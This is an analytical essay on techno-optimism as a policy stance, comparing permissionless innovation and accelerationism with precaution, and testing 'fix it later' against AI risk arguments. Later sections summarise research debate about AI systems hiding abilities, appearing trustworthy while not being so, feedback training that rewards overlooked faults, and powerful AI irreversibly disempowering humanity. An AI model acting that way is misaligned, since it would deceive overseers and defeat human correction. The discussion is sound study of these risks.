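# Techno-optimism as a policy stance: accelerating AI and other breakthrough technologies and fixing side-effects later

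## The stance and where it came from

As a policy stance, techno-optimism is the view that governments should let people develop and release new technologies quickly and deal with the harms as they appear. Its supporters accept that new technologies cause harm, but they think that nobody can predict most of the harms well enough to act on the prediction, that people discover the real ones by using the technology, and that engineers, courts and markets can then repair them. The view covers drugs, crops, drones and power stations as much as software, though much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

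The stance rests on two claims, and evidence can count against either. The first is that a society learns more about a technology's harms, relative to the resources spent and injuries suffered, by releasing it and repairing what goes wrong than by trying to predict the harms. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument famous. It fails wherever trials, laboratory tests or waiting would have revealed the same harm with less total expense and injury. The second claim is that delay is itself a harm when the benefits are large. For example, patients whom a new drug would have saved die during the year a regulator spends reviewing it, even though nobody can identify them afterwards. This claim fails where the benefits are small or where people lose little by getting them late.

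The claims are independent. For example, a doctor may think clinical trials are an excellent way to learn and still want to cut them short in a pandemic.

### Optimism about technology is something else

Many people expect technology to improve the world but still want regulators to test it first. In 2022 the philosopher John Danaher defined techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. The philosopher Peter Königs replied that year that this definition is too demanding, because someone who firmly expects technology to make the world much better is an optimist even if she doesn't think good will prevail overall. Königs instead counted someone as an optimist about a technology if she prefers its arrival to the status quo after weighing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. On this account, a person who gives a technology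 an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of wiping out humankind is a pessimist about it.

That definition compares having a technology with not having it. Officials more often choose between releasing it now and releasing it after another year of testing, and the two comparisons can lead to different decisions. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 100 a year for twenty years and carries a 20% chance of a single harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 200 against benefits of 2,000, so an optimist in Königs's sense welcomes the product. But if a year of testing would certainly reveal the flaw and let the makers remove it, waiting forgoes 100 in benefits and avoids 200 in expected harm, so the same optimist should wait.

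Several things could reverse that answer. If the harm has only a 5% chance of occurring, waiting saves only 50. It also saves only 50 if testing catches just one such flaw in four. Or repair after release may be quick enough to keep the damage far below 1,000. Policy techno-optimists rely mainly on the claims that harms are hard to foresee and quick to repair, and neither claim follows from optimism about the future.

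### The precautionary principle, and rules before and after harm

The main rival to techno-optimism is the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proven the harm. The principle seems to go back to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and has no generally accepted wording. Max More, a futurist who opposes it, sorted the main versions in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005).

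The weak form of the precautionary principle applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which takes this form, a lack of full scientific certainty about such a threat is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible. Under the Wingspread Declaration, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if scientists have not established some of the causal links, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. An even stricter version, which More gives, would permit no new technology until science has proven it harmless. No technology could pass that test, and much techno-optimist writing criticizes this version. The Rio version is harder to criticize because it already requires measures to be worth their cost.

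Rules also differ in when they apply. Licences, approval before sale, bans and moratoria apply before any harm has occurred, while liability, compensation, recalls and prosecution apply afterwards. More prefers the common law, under which people answer for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk, and he likens precaution to a preliminary injunction without a court. Liability can also prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them, but only if victims can find the firm and the firm can pay.

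### More and Thierer

More's own proposal, the proactionary principle, came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a network he had co-founded for enthusiasts of emerging technologies. The first draft, which he offered for public comment, had seven points; the July 2005 revision arranges them under ten headings. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Decision-makers must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They may consider restriction only where a harm is both significantly likely and severe, and even then they should give the harm less weight if people could easily adapt. Where a technology does both good and harm, More would rather compensate for the harm and clean it up than prohibit the technology.

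The proactionary principle leaves room for regulation. In a later article, More asked regulatory agencies to apply the principle where they are involved, which presupposes that some will be. He also tells decision-makers to give irreversible or persistent effects priority over temporary ones, and to revisit their decisions when conditions may have changed. His position on irreversible harm is fairly close to that of the Rio Declaration. The two differ on the default and on who has to prove what.

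His evidence that precaution causes deaths is weaker than his principle. He points to the correlation between a nation's standard of living and its citizens' health, and infers that restrictions which slow the economy will worsen health. That may well be right in general, but a correlation across nations cannot show how many deaths a particular restriction causes. He also lists what the world would lack if past societies had applied the precautionary principle widely: chlorinated water, electricity, X-rays, and travel beyond walking distance. The list is a good argument against the strong form of the principle, but chlorinated water would have had a good chance of being allowed under the Rio wording, since the diseases it prevents were themselves a known and serious harm.

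The writer Kevin Kelly made a better point on his site, The Technium, where he wrote that all technologies cause problems but so does inaction. In a fast-changing environment, he argued, the harm from standing still may become visible only over time. If so, restricting a technology, like releasing one, can cause harm that people discover late.

Adam Thierer gave the American policy debate its working term, "permissionless innovation". It means that people may develop and deploy new technologies without prior approval, and the law acts on harms afterwards. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that this should be the default. To handle harms, he looks to education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law, above all the common law.

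Thierer's main example is the internet. Commercial use was prohibited until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and antisocial. Browsers, online shops and search engines followed quickly after the network opened to business in the early 1990s. Thierer thinks the people who imposed the ban meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing.

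This case supports the claim about delay well, because the loss was large and nobody could have itemised it at the time. It is a single case, though, and Thierer picked it knowing how it ended. It also offers little evidence on the claim about learning, because it shows what was lost under the ban but not how well anyone has since repaired the internet's harms. Thierer wants to extend the rule from information to physical things, including commercial drones, smart cars and medical products. He objects, for example, to the Food and Drug Administration's order that the company 23andMe stop marketing a $99 home genetic test. Medical tests and websites fail in different ways, so the internet's record cannot settle how well the rule would work for physical products.

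Thierer also words his exception in two inconsistent ways. In his preface, innovation may continue unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In his introduction, policymakers should not impose preventive restrictions without clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm". A good forecast would meet the first standard, but the second requires harm that has already occurred. The difference hardly matters for a taxi app, but if a harm could happen only once, the second standard would rule out restrictions to prevent it.

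### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

In 2023 the argument moved to AI and grew louder. In June, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published a nearly 7,000-word essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". His firm invests in technology companies, so he has money at stake. He wanted the free market to decide the future of AI, according to the firm's summary in Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*. He also argued that China was developing AI quickly and for authoritarian uses. His remedy, the technology news site Fudzilla reported, was to drive AI into the economy and society as fast and hard as possible.

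In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduced, Andreessen conceded one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He still rejected a ban, because AI consists of mathematics and code and is far easier to obtain than plutonium. His argument is that restriction cannot work, not that anyone can repair the harm. It is weaker for the largest AI models, whose training takes computing power that few organisations can afford.

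In October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, embracing accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". This goes beyond Thierer's permissionless innovation, under which officials stand aside by default, because accelerationists want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. The manifesto contains few concrete proposals beyond building nuclear power and discarding the precautionary principle, which Andreessen calls deeply immoral. He lists "risk management", "tech ethics" and "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) among the names for what he describes as a campaign against technology.

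Andreessen makes both of the stance's claims in their most extreme form in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology created. No evidence could count against that, since a believer can always say that the fix for a remaining harm hasn't been invented yet. He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, are "a form of murder". He doesn't estimate how many there would be. He also leaves out the deaths that a hasty release might cause, which the same reasoning would require him to count.

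The manifesto makes one useful economic argument. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, with the rest going to society. If that is right, delay mostly hurts ordinary users, not investors. But the finding covers only how benefits are divided, and harms can also fall on people who never bought the product. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) included the blunter complaint that he ignores or belittles evidence of technology's social and economic harms.

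The slogan "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is slightly older than Andreessen's essays. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022; Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of that tendency, which people should help along. They think central control does badly because officials work with crude models and partial information about a system too complex to steer. They conclude that governments should let the free market find uses for new technologies and avoid over-regulation, which suppresses variety.

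The founders argue for variety using Fisher's theorem from biology, under which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. The analogy supports the case for many competing firms, but it is much weaker for risks to everyone at once, because selection improves a population by letting some members fail while others survive. The founders' goal also differs from Thierer's. They want intelligence to spread, have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and appeal to the "will of the universe". Even if the physics were sound, a natural tendency would not by itself give people a reason to promote it.

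According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, both have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, but they object to fear as the main guide. Their reply to caution, according to the same article, is that people "will only learn by doing", which restates the older argument about learning. Not everyone who wants faster progress accepts the whole stance. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, for example, would favour defensive technologies over others.

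### When "fix it later" can work

None of these writers sets out when repair after release succeeds, though More comes close when he ranks irreversible effects above temporary ones. This report proposes the four conditions below as a test of the claim about learning and repair, and later sections apply it to historical and recent cases. A technology that fails the test may still deserve early release if delay would do more harm than the irreparable damage, but its supporters then have to show how large the benefit is and cannot rely on a promise to fix things afterwards.

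1. **The harm shows itself in time.** Somebody has to notice it while a change of course is still affordable. A burn shows at once. A cancer that takes twenty years to develop may show only after millions of people have had the exposure. The Collingridge dilemma describes the general difficulty: early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and by the time people know the effects, change is hard.

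2. **People can trace the harm to its cause.** A crashed car leaves a wreck that an engineer can take apart. A small rise in a common illness has many possible causes, and until someone separates them, a court does not know whom to hold liable and a designer does not know what to alter.

3. **Someone can undo the harm or compensate for it.** This applies to the technology as well as to the damage. A manufacturer can recall a car, but nobody can recall an organism that breeds in the wild or a computer file that thousands of strangers have copied. Compensation has limits too. It can replace lost income, it can only support the family of someone who has died, and after a catastrophe large enough there may be nobody left to pay or to receive it.

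4. **Someone has both the power and the motive to act.** Customers who suffer from a product can stop buying it, and the seller then has a reason to improve it. If the injured people are bystanders, the seller loses no sales, and the motive has to come from a lawsuit, a regulator or public anger. Power can be missing as well: a regulator may want a repair and lack the legal authority to order it, or the firm responsible may have gone bankrupt before the claims arrive.

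## The argument that societies learn by correcting errors, and its limits

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Thierer has credited as the inspiration for *Permissionless Innovation*, contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, while resilience means coping with them once they have appeared and learning from them. In medicine, according to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, a law that forbids a drug until its maker has proven it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly get new drugs to patients with a new disease provides resilience. Wildavsky thought modern societies put too much into anticipation and too little into resilience.

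Wildavsky (1979) had made the core of the case nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He was answering readers who might take the accident as proof that engineers had not tried hard enough to remove risk. He argued that nobody learns without error, and that a rule of "no trials without guarantees against error" would stop every new activity along with nuclear power. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

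### The premises

Wildavsky's axiom of connectedness holds that the same acts and objects produce both benefits and harms. A general anaesthetic, for example, makes surgery bearable and occasionally kills a patient. If most technologies work this way, a regulator who removes a danger usually removes some protection too. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the sociologist James Short's review essay on the book, Wildavsky therefore wants policymakers to ask whether a technology does more good than harm, rather than whether it is harmless. The axiom fits some technologies better than others. A manufacturer can add a guard to a circular saw and lose almost none of its usefulness, and in such cases connectedness gives no reason to accept the harm.

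He also holds that people cannot foresee most harms. Scientists can imagine many dangers, but only a few will turn out to be real, and some real dangers will occur to nobody. Suppose there are 100 suspected hazards, of which three are real, and three real hazards that nobody suspects. Guarding against each suspected hazard costs 10. If each real hazard does damage worth 100 before someone repairs it, guarding against the whole list costs 1,300 in all, including 300 in damage from the unsuspected hazards, while waiting costs 600. But if each real hazard does damage worth 500, guarding costs 2,500 in all and waiting costs 3,000. So poor foresight justifies waiting only if the harms also stay fairly small.

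Wildavsky relies on small trials to find out which dangers are real. Short quotes him as saying that people must "sample the unknown in small doses" to maintain their ability to handle surprises. In his letter, Wildavsky wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that engineers remove the faults as they gain experience, so that later users share the cost of finding them.

Widespread use can reveal rare harms that testing misses. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing an injury. Among 100,000 users, about ten injuries should occur, but someone still has to count them and connect them with the product.

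The phrase "small doses" limits how far Wildavsky's argument supports quick release. A clinical trial that starts with a few dozen volunteers and then enlarges the group is trial and error in small doses, even though a regulator requires it, whereas a product that reaches a hundred million people within months is not. His reasoning supports learning from experience, but it doesn't show that the experience must come from selling the product to everyone.

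Wildavsky's next premise is that preventing errors by limiting trials also prevents people from learning from those errors. The second generation of a technology cannot improve on the first if nobody built the first. Existing hazards also continue, because people lose the chance to discover something safer. Wildavsky adds that proving no harm will ever occur is extremely expensive, because researchers have to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. This is a strong objection to requiring proof of harmlessness, but a much weaker objection to requiring a year of testing, because testing produces knowledge too.

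Finally, he argues that general resources protect people better than specific forecasts do. Money, skills, hospitals and spare capacity help against almost any danger, including those nobody predicted, while a precaution against one danger is wasted if that danger turns out to be imaginary. He compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with the slightly weaker one that devastated Managua, Nicaragua, the following year. An article on Econlib, an economics reference site, makes the same point by comparing nations, noting that people in rich countries are on average far healthier and live far longer than people in poor ones.

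Reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the *Cato Journal*, the economist Martin Katzman (1988) accepted that this holds on average but doubted that it holds for each further increase in wealth. He pointed out that infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most industrialised nations, and that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. A restriction costs a country some fraction of its income and does not turn a rich country into a poor one, so the relevant effect is that of the last few percent of income. More also infers deaths from living standards without showing that the relationship holds for such small changes.

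The earthquakes are also a less clear example than Wildavsky needs. A rich city can pay for rescue teams, which provide resilience, but it can also enforce a building code, which is anticipation. Short makes a similar objection about public health. Wildavsky argued that since society gets safer while new hazards keep appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that people became safer partly because governments set up the monitoring that found them.

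### Letting the parts take the risks

Wildavsky derives what he calls the rule of sacrifice from uncertainty and connectedness. The rule says that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. For example, when one firm tries a new process and goes bankrupt, other firms see why, and the industry becomes safer. A system that shields its parts from risk loses its ability to adapt. Wildavsky supports this with the ecologist C. S. Holling's finding that animal and plant populations living in harsh, fluctuating conditions absorb climatic extremes better than those living in mild, stable ones.

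Wildavsky concedes, however, that his argument concerns total benefits and harms and largely leaves out who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. Short objects that this neglects fairness, since vague future benefits will hardly comfort people whose lives are damaged by someone else's mistake. He also doubts that firms learn as the theory requires, because hiding an error is often in a company's short-term interest. He notes that governments also cut corners and conceal information, and that unions and professionals pursue their own interests too. If an error stays hidden, only the people who already knew about it can learn from the injury.

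Lawsuits are one way to make firms learn from the harm they cause. Wildavsky approved of the older law of negligence, which made people pay for harm they had carelessly caused. He thought American courts had spoiled it by moving towards strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless. As a result, he argued, firms and towns spent heavily on avoiding suits and got very little safety for the money. Katzman found the criticism odd, because a court that spreads the cost of an accident is providing resilience, and people may accept a risky technology more readily if they expect compensation. Short added that injury law had not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that appear only later.

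The rule of sacrifice also works only if the parts of a system fail separately. Wildavsky acknowledges that backup parts and competing firms protect a system only as long as one failure does not cause the others. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, applied the rule to AI without discussing this condition. The post criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that year, and concluded that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy because it lets parts of the system face risks.

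Open release lets many people look for faults independently, which is a real advantage. But if thousands of firms build products on the same model, every product inherits its flaws, and the products may fail together. Whether open models make the whole system more resilient depends on how varied the models are and how bad the worst flaw could be. We can't determine either from the rule of sacrifice alone.

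### When Wildavsky would prevent harm in advance

According to Short, *Searching for Safety* allows for anticipation only if people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. If a town's river floods every spring and its engineers know how to build a levee, the town should build one. If either condition fails, Wildavsky would shift effort towards resilience. For example, doctors may be confident that a new strain of influenza will arrive but not know which vaccine will work against it. Spare hospital beds are then a better purchase than a large stock of what may be the wrong vaccine.

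Neither condition covers how bad the harm would be, but Wildavsky considered that elsewhere. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they came. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a nation with several sources of energy can cope with the failure of any one of them. He saw little danger of nuclear power becoming dominant at the time.

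Wildavsky wanted a balance with more resilience, but he wrote that relying on it alone would overload people's capacity to respond, so he was not an accelerationist. The abstract of *Searching for Safety* also grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

He never supplied a rule for dangers that are both unfamiliar and catastrophic, and Katzman's own rule doesn't cover them either. Katzman thought that prevention is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, and that for unfamiliar ones, where prediction is difficult or impossible, a general capacity for emergency response may be more cost-effective. That is sensible advice about a new solvent. But when an unfamiliar technology might do unlimited damage, its dangers are hard to predict and emergency response is useless, so neither strategy looks good.

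Wildavsky objected to simply playing safe in such a case. He argued that a risk assessment already multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is, so someone who then adds "let's be conservative" counts the danger twice. This is right if the assessment gave the worst outcomes their proper weight. If analysts left out an outcome because they could not put a number on it, extra caution corrects the omission.

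### Deutsch: problems are soluble, given knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar policy from a more general starting point. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid if they have the right knowledge. He concludes that every evil is due to a lack of knowledge and that every problem can be solved in principle, although solving one always brings new ones.

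Deutsch distrusts forecasts for a different reason than Wildavsky, who thinks that predicting harms costs too much and fails too often. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. A forecaster in 1900 could not have weighed the dangers of nuclear power or the benefits of antibiotics. Since future harms and remedies both depend on discoveries that nobody has made, Deutsch thinks a society should prepare by getting richer and learning faster. If it avoided everything not known to be safe, it would lack the means to deal with unforeseen dangers, some of which, such as asteroids and new diseases, will come whether or not anyone invents anything.

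This is more careful than Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem. Deutsch accepts that people may fail to find the knowledge in time, and that many past civilisations did fail. But "soluble" means only that a solution exists. Policymakers mostly want to know whether people will find it before the damage is done, which is also the main issue in the dispute over early release.

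The principle also doesn't specify the order in which people should acquire knowledge. If knowledge is what protects us, then learning how a product fails before selling it is also progress, and so is funding defences before the threat arrives. Deutsch has a good argument for more research of every kind, but it supports quick release only if use produces the relevant knowledge sooner, or at lower cost, than research does, and that varies from one technology to another.

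### Collingridge's remedy: prefer decisions that are cheap to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, agreed with Wildavsky that people cannot foresee most effects of a technology, but he drew a more demanding conclusion. Much of his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the source of the Collingridge dilemma, explains why a technology gets harder to change as it spreads. Other things adapt to the technology until nobody can change it without changing them too. For example, once most households own cars, builders put homes and shops where only drivers can reach them, so a city that later wants fewer cars has to change where homes and shops are as well as how traffic moves.

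Collingridge proposed that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions they can correct, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he thought would not work. In his sense, a decision is good if people can discover its errors quickly, the errors do little damage in the meantime, and people can reverse the decision cheaply. He was suspicious of technologies that come in very large units, take many years to build, and need a lot of capital and special infrastructure. A design mistake in a large reactor may take a decade to show and then affect every reactor of that type, whereas a firm that builds small turbines can change next year's model.

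A simple calculation shows what the advice costs. Suppose one version of a technology brings benefits worth 100 and would cost 500 to undo if it proved harmful, and another brings only 80 but would cost 50 to undo. The first is better if the chance of harm is below about 4.4%, and the second is better above that. Someone who has no idea what the chance is would do well to accept the smaller benefit. (Economists have formal models of what it is worth to keep such options open.)

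The remedy partly helps techno-optimists because it favours small early trials over waiting for a forecast that will never be good enough. It also applies the same test to a prohibition as to a release. Officials can formally lift a ban in a day, but the field may take years to recover if researchers have found other work and investors have gone elsewhere.

A promise to fix a technology's side-effects later is credible only if the technology will still be easy to change by then. Anyone who makes that promise therefore has a reason to avoid whatever would make fixing harder, above all very rapid adoption and dependence on a single supplier. Moving faster reveals harms sooner, because more use exposes more of them, but it also means that people sooner become too dependent on the technology for it to be changed. Accelerationists have to assume that the harms will be discovered before that happens,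 which is an empirical question.

AI products differ a good deal by this test. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it overnight, as long as customers have not built their work around it. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can publish a better version but cannot take back the old one. Collingridge would presumably ask for much stronger assurance before the second kind of release than before the first, whereas permissionless innovation sets the same default for both.

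### Errors that nobody survives

Wildavsky, Deutsch and Collingridge all assume that somebody will survive an error and learn from it. Critics of rapid AI development say this is not a safe assumption for the most capable systems. They also say that trial and error works only if people notice errors early enough to act on them. The claims that an error could be fatal, stay hidden, or unfold too fast to correct are separate, and each needs its own evidence.

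In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that people learned to manage wild animals, car accidents and epidemics by living through them, and that humanity as a whole could recover from even the worst of these disasters. Nobody would be able to learn from an existential catastrophe, so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work. People would have to anticipate the danger, even if they are bad at doing so.

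If a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious but survivable accident, the accident will probably happen within a century, and engineers can then reduce the risk. An accident that nobody survives leaves no one to make such improvements, and a constant 1% annual risk of one amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. A long run of safe years is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can look back on such a record only if the catastrophe has not happened.

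Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, but their calculations beforehand indicated that it could not. Anticipating the risk worked in this case because the physics was good enough to answer the question. It is much less clear that anyone has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

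Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so, and nobody gets a second attempt if those methods fail. They compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and careful teams have lost many probes to faults that appeared only in flight. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the development of such powerful AI systems everywhere.

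Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), accepts half of this. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky treats as one. Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

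Christiano gives several reasons. Researchers can already build small models of the failures they fear and study those. Developers train systems continuously as abilities rise, so the process doesn't require a sudden jump from weak systems to strong ones. Training also rewards impressive work, which makes it hard for a system to hide its abilities for long, so slightly less impressive systems should appear before any that could overpower people. Some of those earlier systems could help with alignment research. He says his disagreements are "mostly stated without argument" and that nobody really knows how hard the problem is, so these are an expert's judgments rather than results.

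Christiano's reply gives techno-optimists only limited support, because he also thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He writes that humanity usually solves technical problems after its failures become impossible to ignore. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the scientific problem only a little harder but the institutional problem vastly harder.

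Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Christiano about how far lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on methods that work on weaker systems failing at some point on stronger ones, without enough warning for anyone to repair them. Christiano's depends on the change being gradual enough that most failures appear first in a mild form. Using his argument to justify speed also requires developers to stop and act on the mild failures when they see them. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 are some evidence on whether developers do so.

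### Errors that nobody sees

A survivable error can still go uncorrected if nobody notices it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works. He expects humanity to survive if this loop works for AI, so he thinks researchers should concentrate on the cases in which it doesn't. He thinks the loop most often fails at the step where people should see what goes wrong.

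His example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon learn to write programs that fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers are no better off and undetected faults accumulate. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that rewards fewer error messages will keep the practices that reduce them.

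Wentworth thinks that a standard way of training chatbots does the same thing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes faults that the raters notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook, even if the system is not very capable and has nothing resembling an intention to deceive. A company that repeats the process until it sees no more problems may have removed only the signs of them.

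The mechanism is real, but how much it matters depends on whether people have another way of detecting errors. An executive who doubts the dashboard can call some customers. AI developers can reserve tests that they never use in training, hire outsiders to look for faults, or examine a model's internal workings. Wentworth goes too far if he means that feedback training leaves people unable to detect problems. His argument does show that reported improvements on a developer's own measure are a poor reason for confidence once the developer has trained against it.

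People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works perfectly, and publishes it without thinking to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. No amount of testing it as a generator would reveal that risk. In a second story, a medieval lord watches a rival's technician prepare gunpowder. An adviser could tell him the truth about what the powder does or lie, but the lord knows too little to tell which without a dangerous experiment. And some harms, like those of leaded petrol, show only after decades of large-scale use, so no test could reveal them before they happened.

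Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology, so hidden problems ended in disasters that people survived. His argument about hidden errors therefore depends on the argument about fatal ones. For harms short of extinction, the disaster does eventually reveal the problem, and Wildavsky could fairly say that societies still learn, though slowly and after much harm.

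Christiano disputes the pessimism about checking. He argues that verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in nearly every field of research and development, and he thinks the same will hold for AI systems' contributions to alignment research. He also thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI system might behave well only to look trustworthy. If they can solve that problem, they can then see the others and work on them in the usual way.

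A later essay in the same debate, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), considers an AI system that is somewhat powerful, more or less under control, and willing to accept correction in situations like those it was trained in. It examines whether careful developers could improve such a system step by step until it accepted correction in every situation. The author takes this possibility seriously but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

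The argument for learning by use requires that checking continue to take less effort than building, and that someone with an independent measure do the checking. The critic's argument requires that some important faults would escape every practical check until the damage was done. Each argument probably holds for some AI applications. A programmer can test whether generated code runs, although a program may pass its tests and still contain a security hole. It is hard to say how anyone would test a system's advice about what a person should want from life.

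### Errors that move faster than repair

Correction takes time, because people must notice a harm, find its cause, agree on a remedy and carry it out. If that takes a year and the harm doubles every year, the problem will be twice as large by the time the remedy is in place as when people first noticed it. If the harm doubles every month, the problem will be about 4,000 times as large, and noticing the error may have made no difference.

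Wentworth mentions one version of this for AI, in which capabilities jump suddenly and the first design to go through the jump must already be right, though he does not think this is the most robust reason why the loop fails. Christiano rejects sharp jumps, but he still expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably in years rather than decades. He sees a real chance that it takes only months, a period in which legislatures rarely do anything complicated.

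The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is much more time to correct errors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they treat AI as a technology that people will adopt and control much as they did earlier ones. They argue that an invention changes society only as organisations learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If that is right, most errors will spread slowly enough for people to correct them.

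They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, along with policies to reduce uncertainty. They oppose drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their reasons resemble Wildavsky's. An insurer can set a price from records of past accidents, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so they argue that probability estimates are a poor basis for policy. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against the "false comfort of prediction" and say they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, not only potentially catastrophic ones.

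Their resilience takes a good deal of advance work. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy capabilities that effective defences require;
- doing things that would help however AI develops;
- taking measures that assume AI stays under human control.

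Someone has to pay for these defences before the harm arrives, and has to decide roughly which harms to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to monitor risks and to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself, which goes beyond letting the courts deal with injuries afterwards. They do support rapid adoption, but a government that cited them in favour of it and then declined to fund the defences would be following only part of their advice.

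Slow adoption protects people from some harms better than from others. If hospitals take fifteen years to rely on AI diagnosis, a flaw in it can injure few patients in the first year. But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow a criminal who uses AI to attack one, and an accident in a developer's own laboratory can happen before any customer uses the technology. The risk in such cases depends on how quickly defenders can use a new capability compared with attackers or developers. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that defenders can keep up, but the slow spread of past technologies through the economy does not establish this.

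In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack critic oliviahelens grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. She thinks the important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. A reader could even accept all of the paper's observations about factories and offices and still worry about a single system that escapes control.

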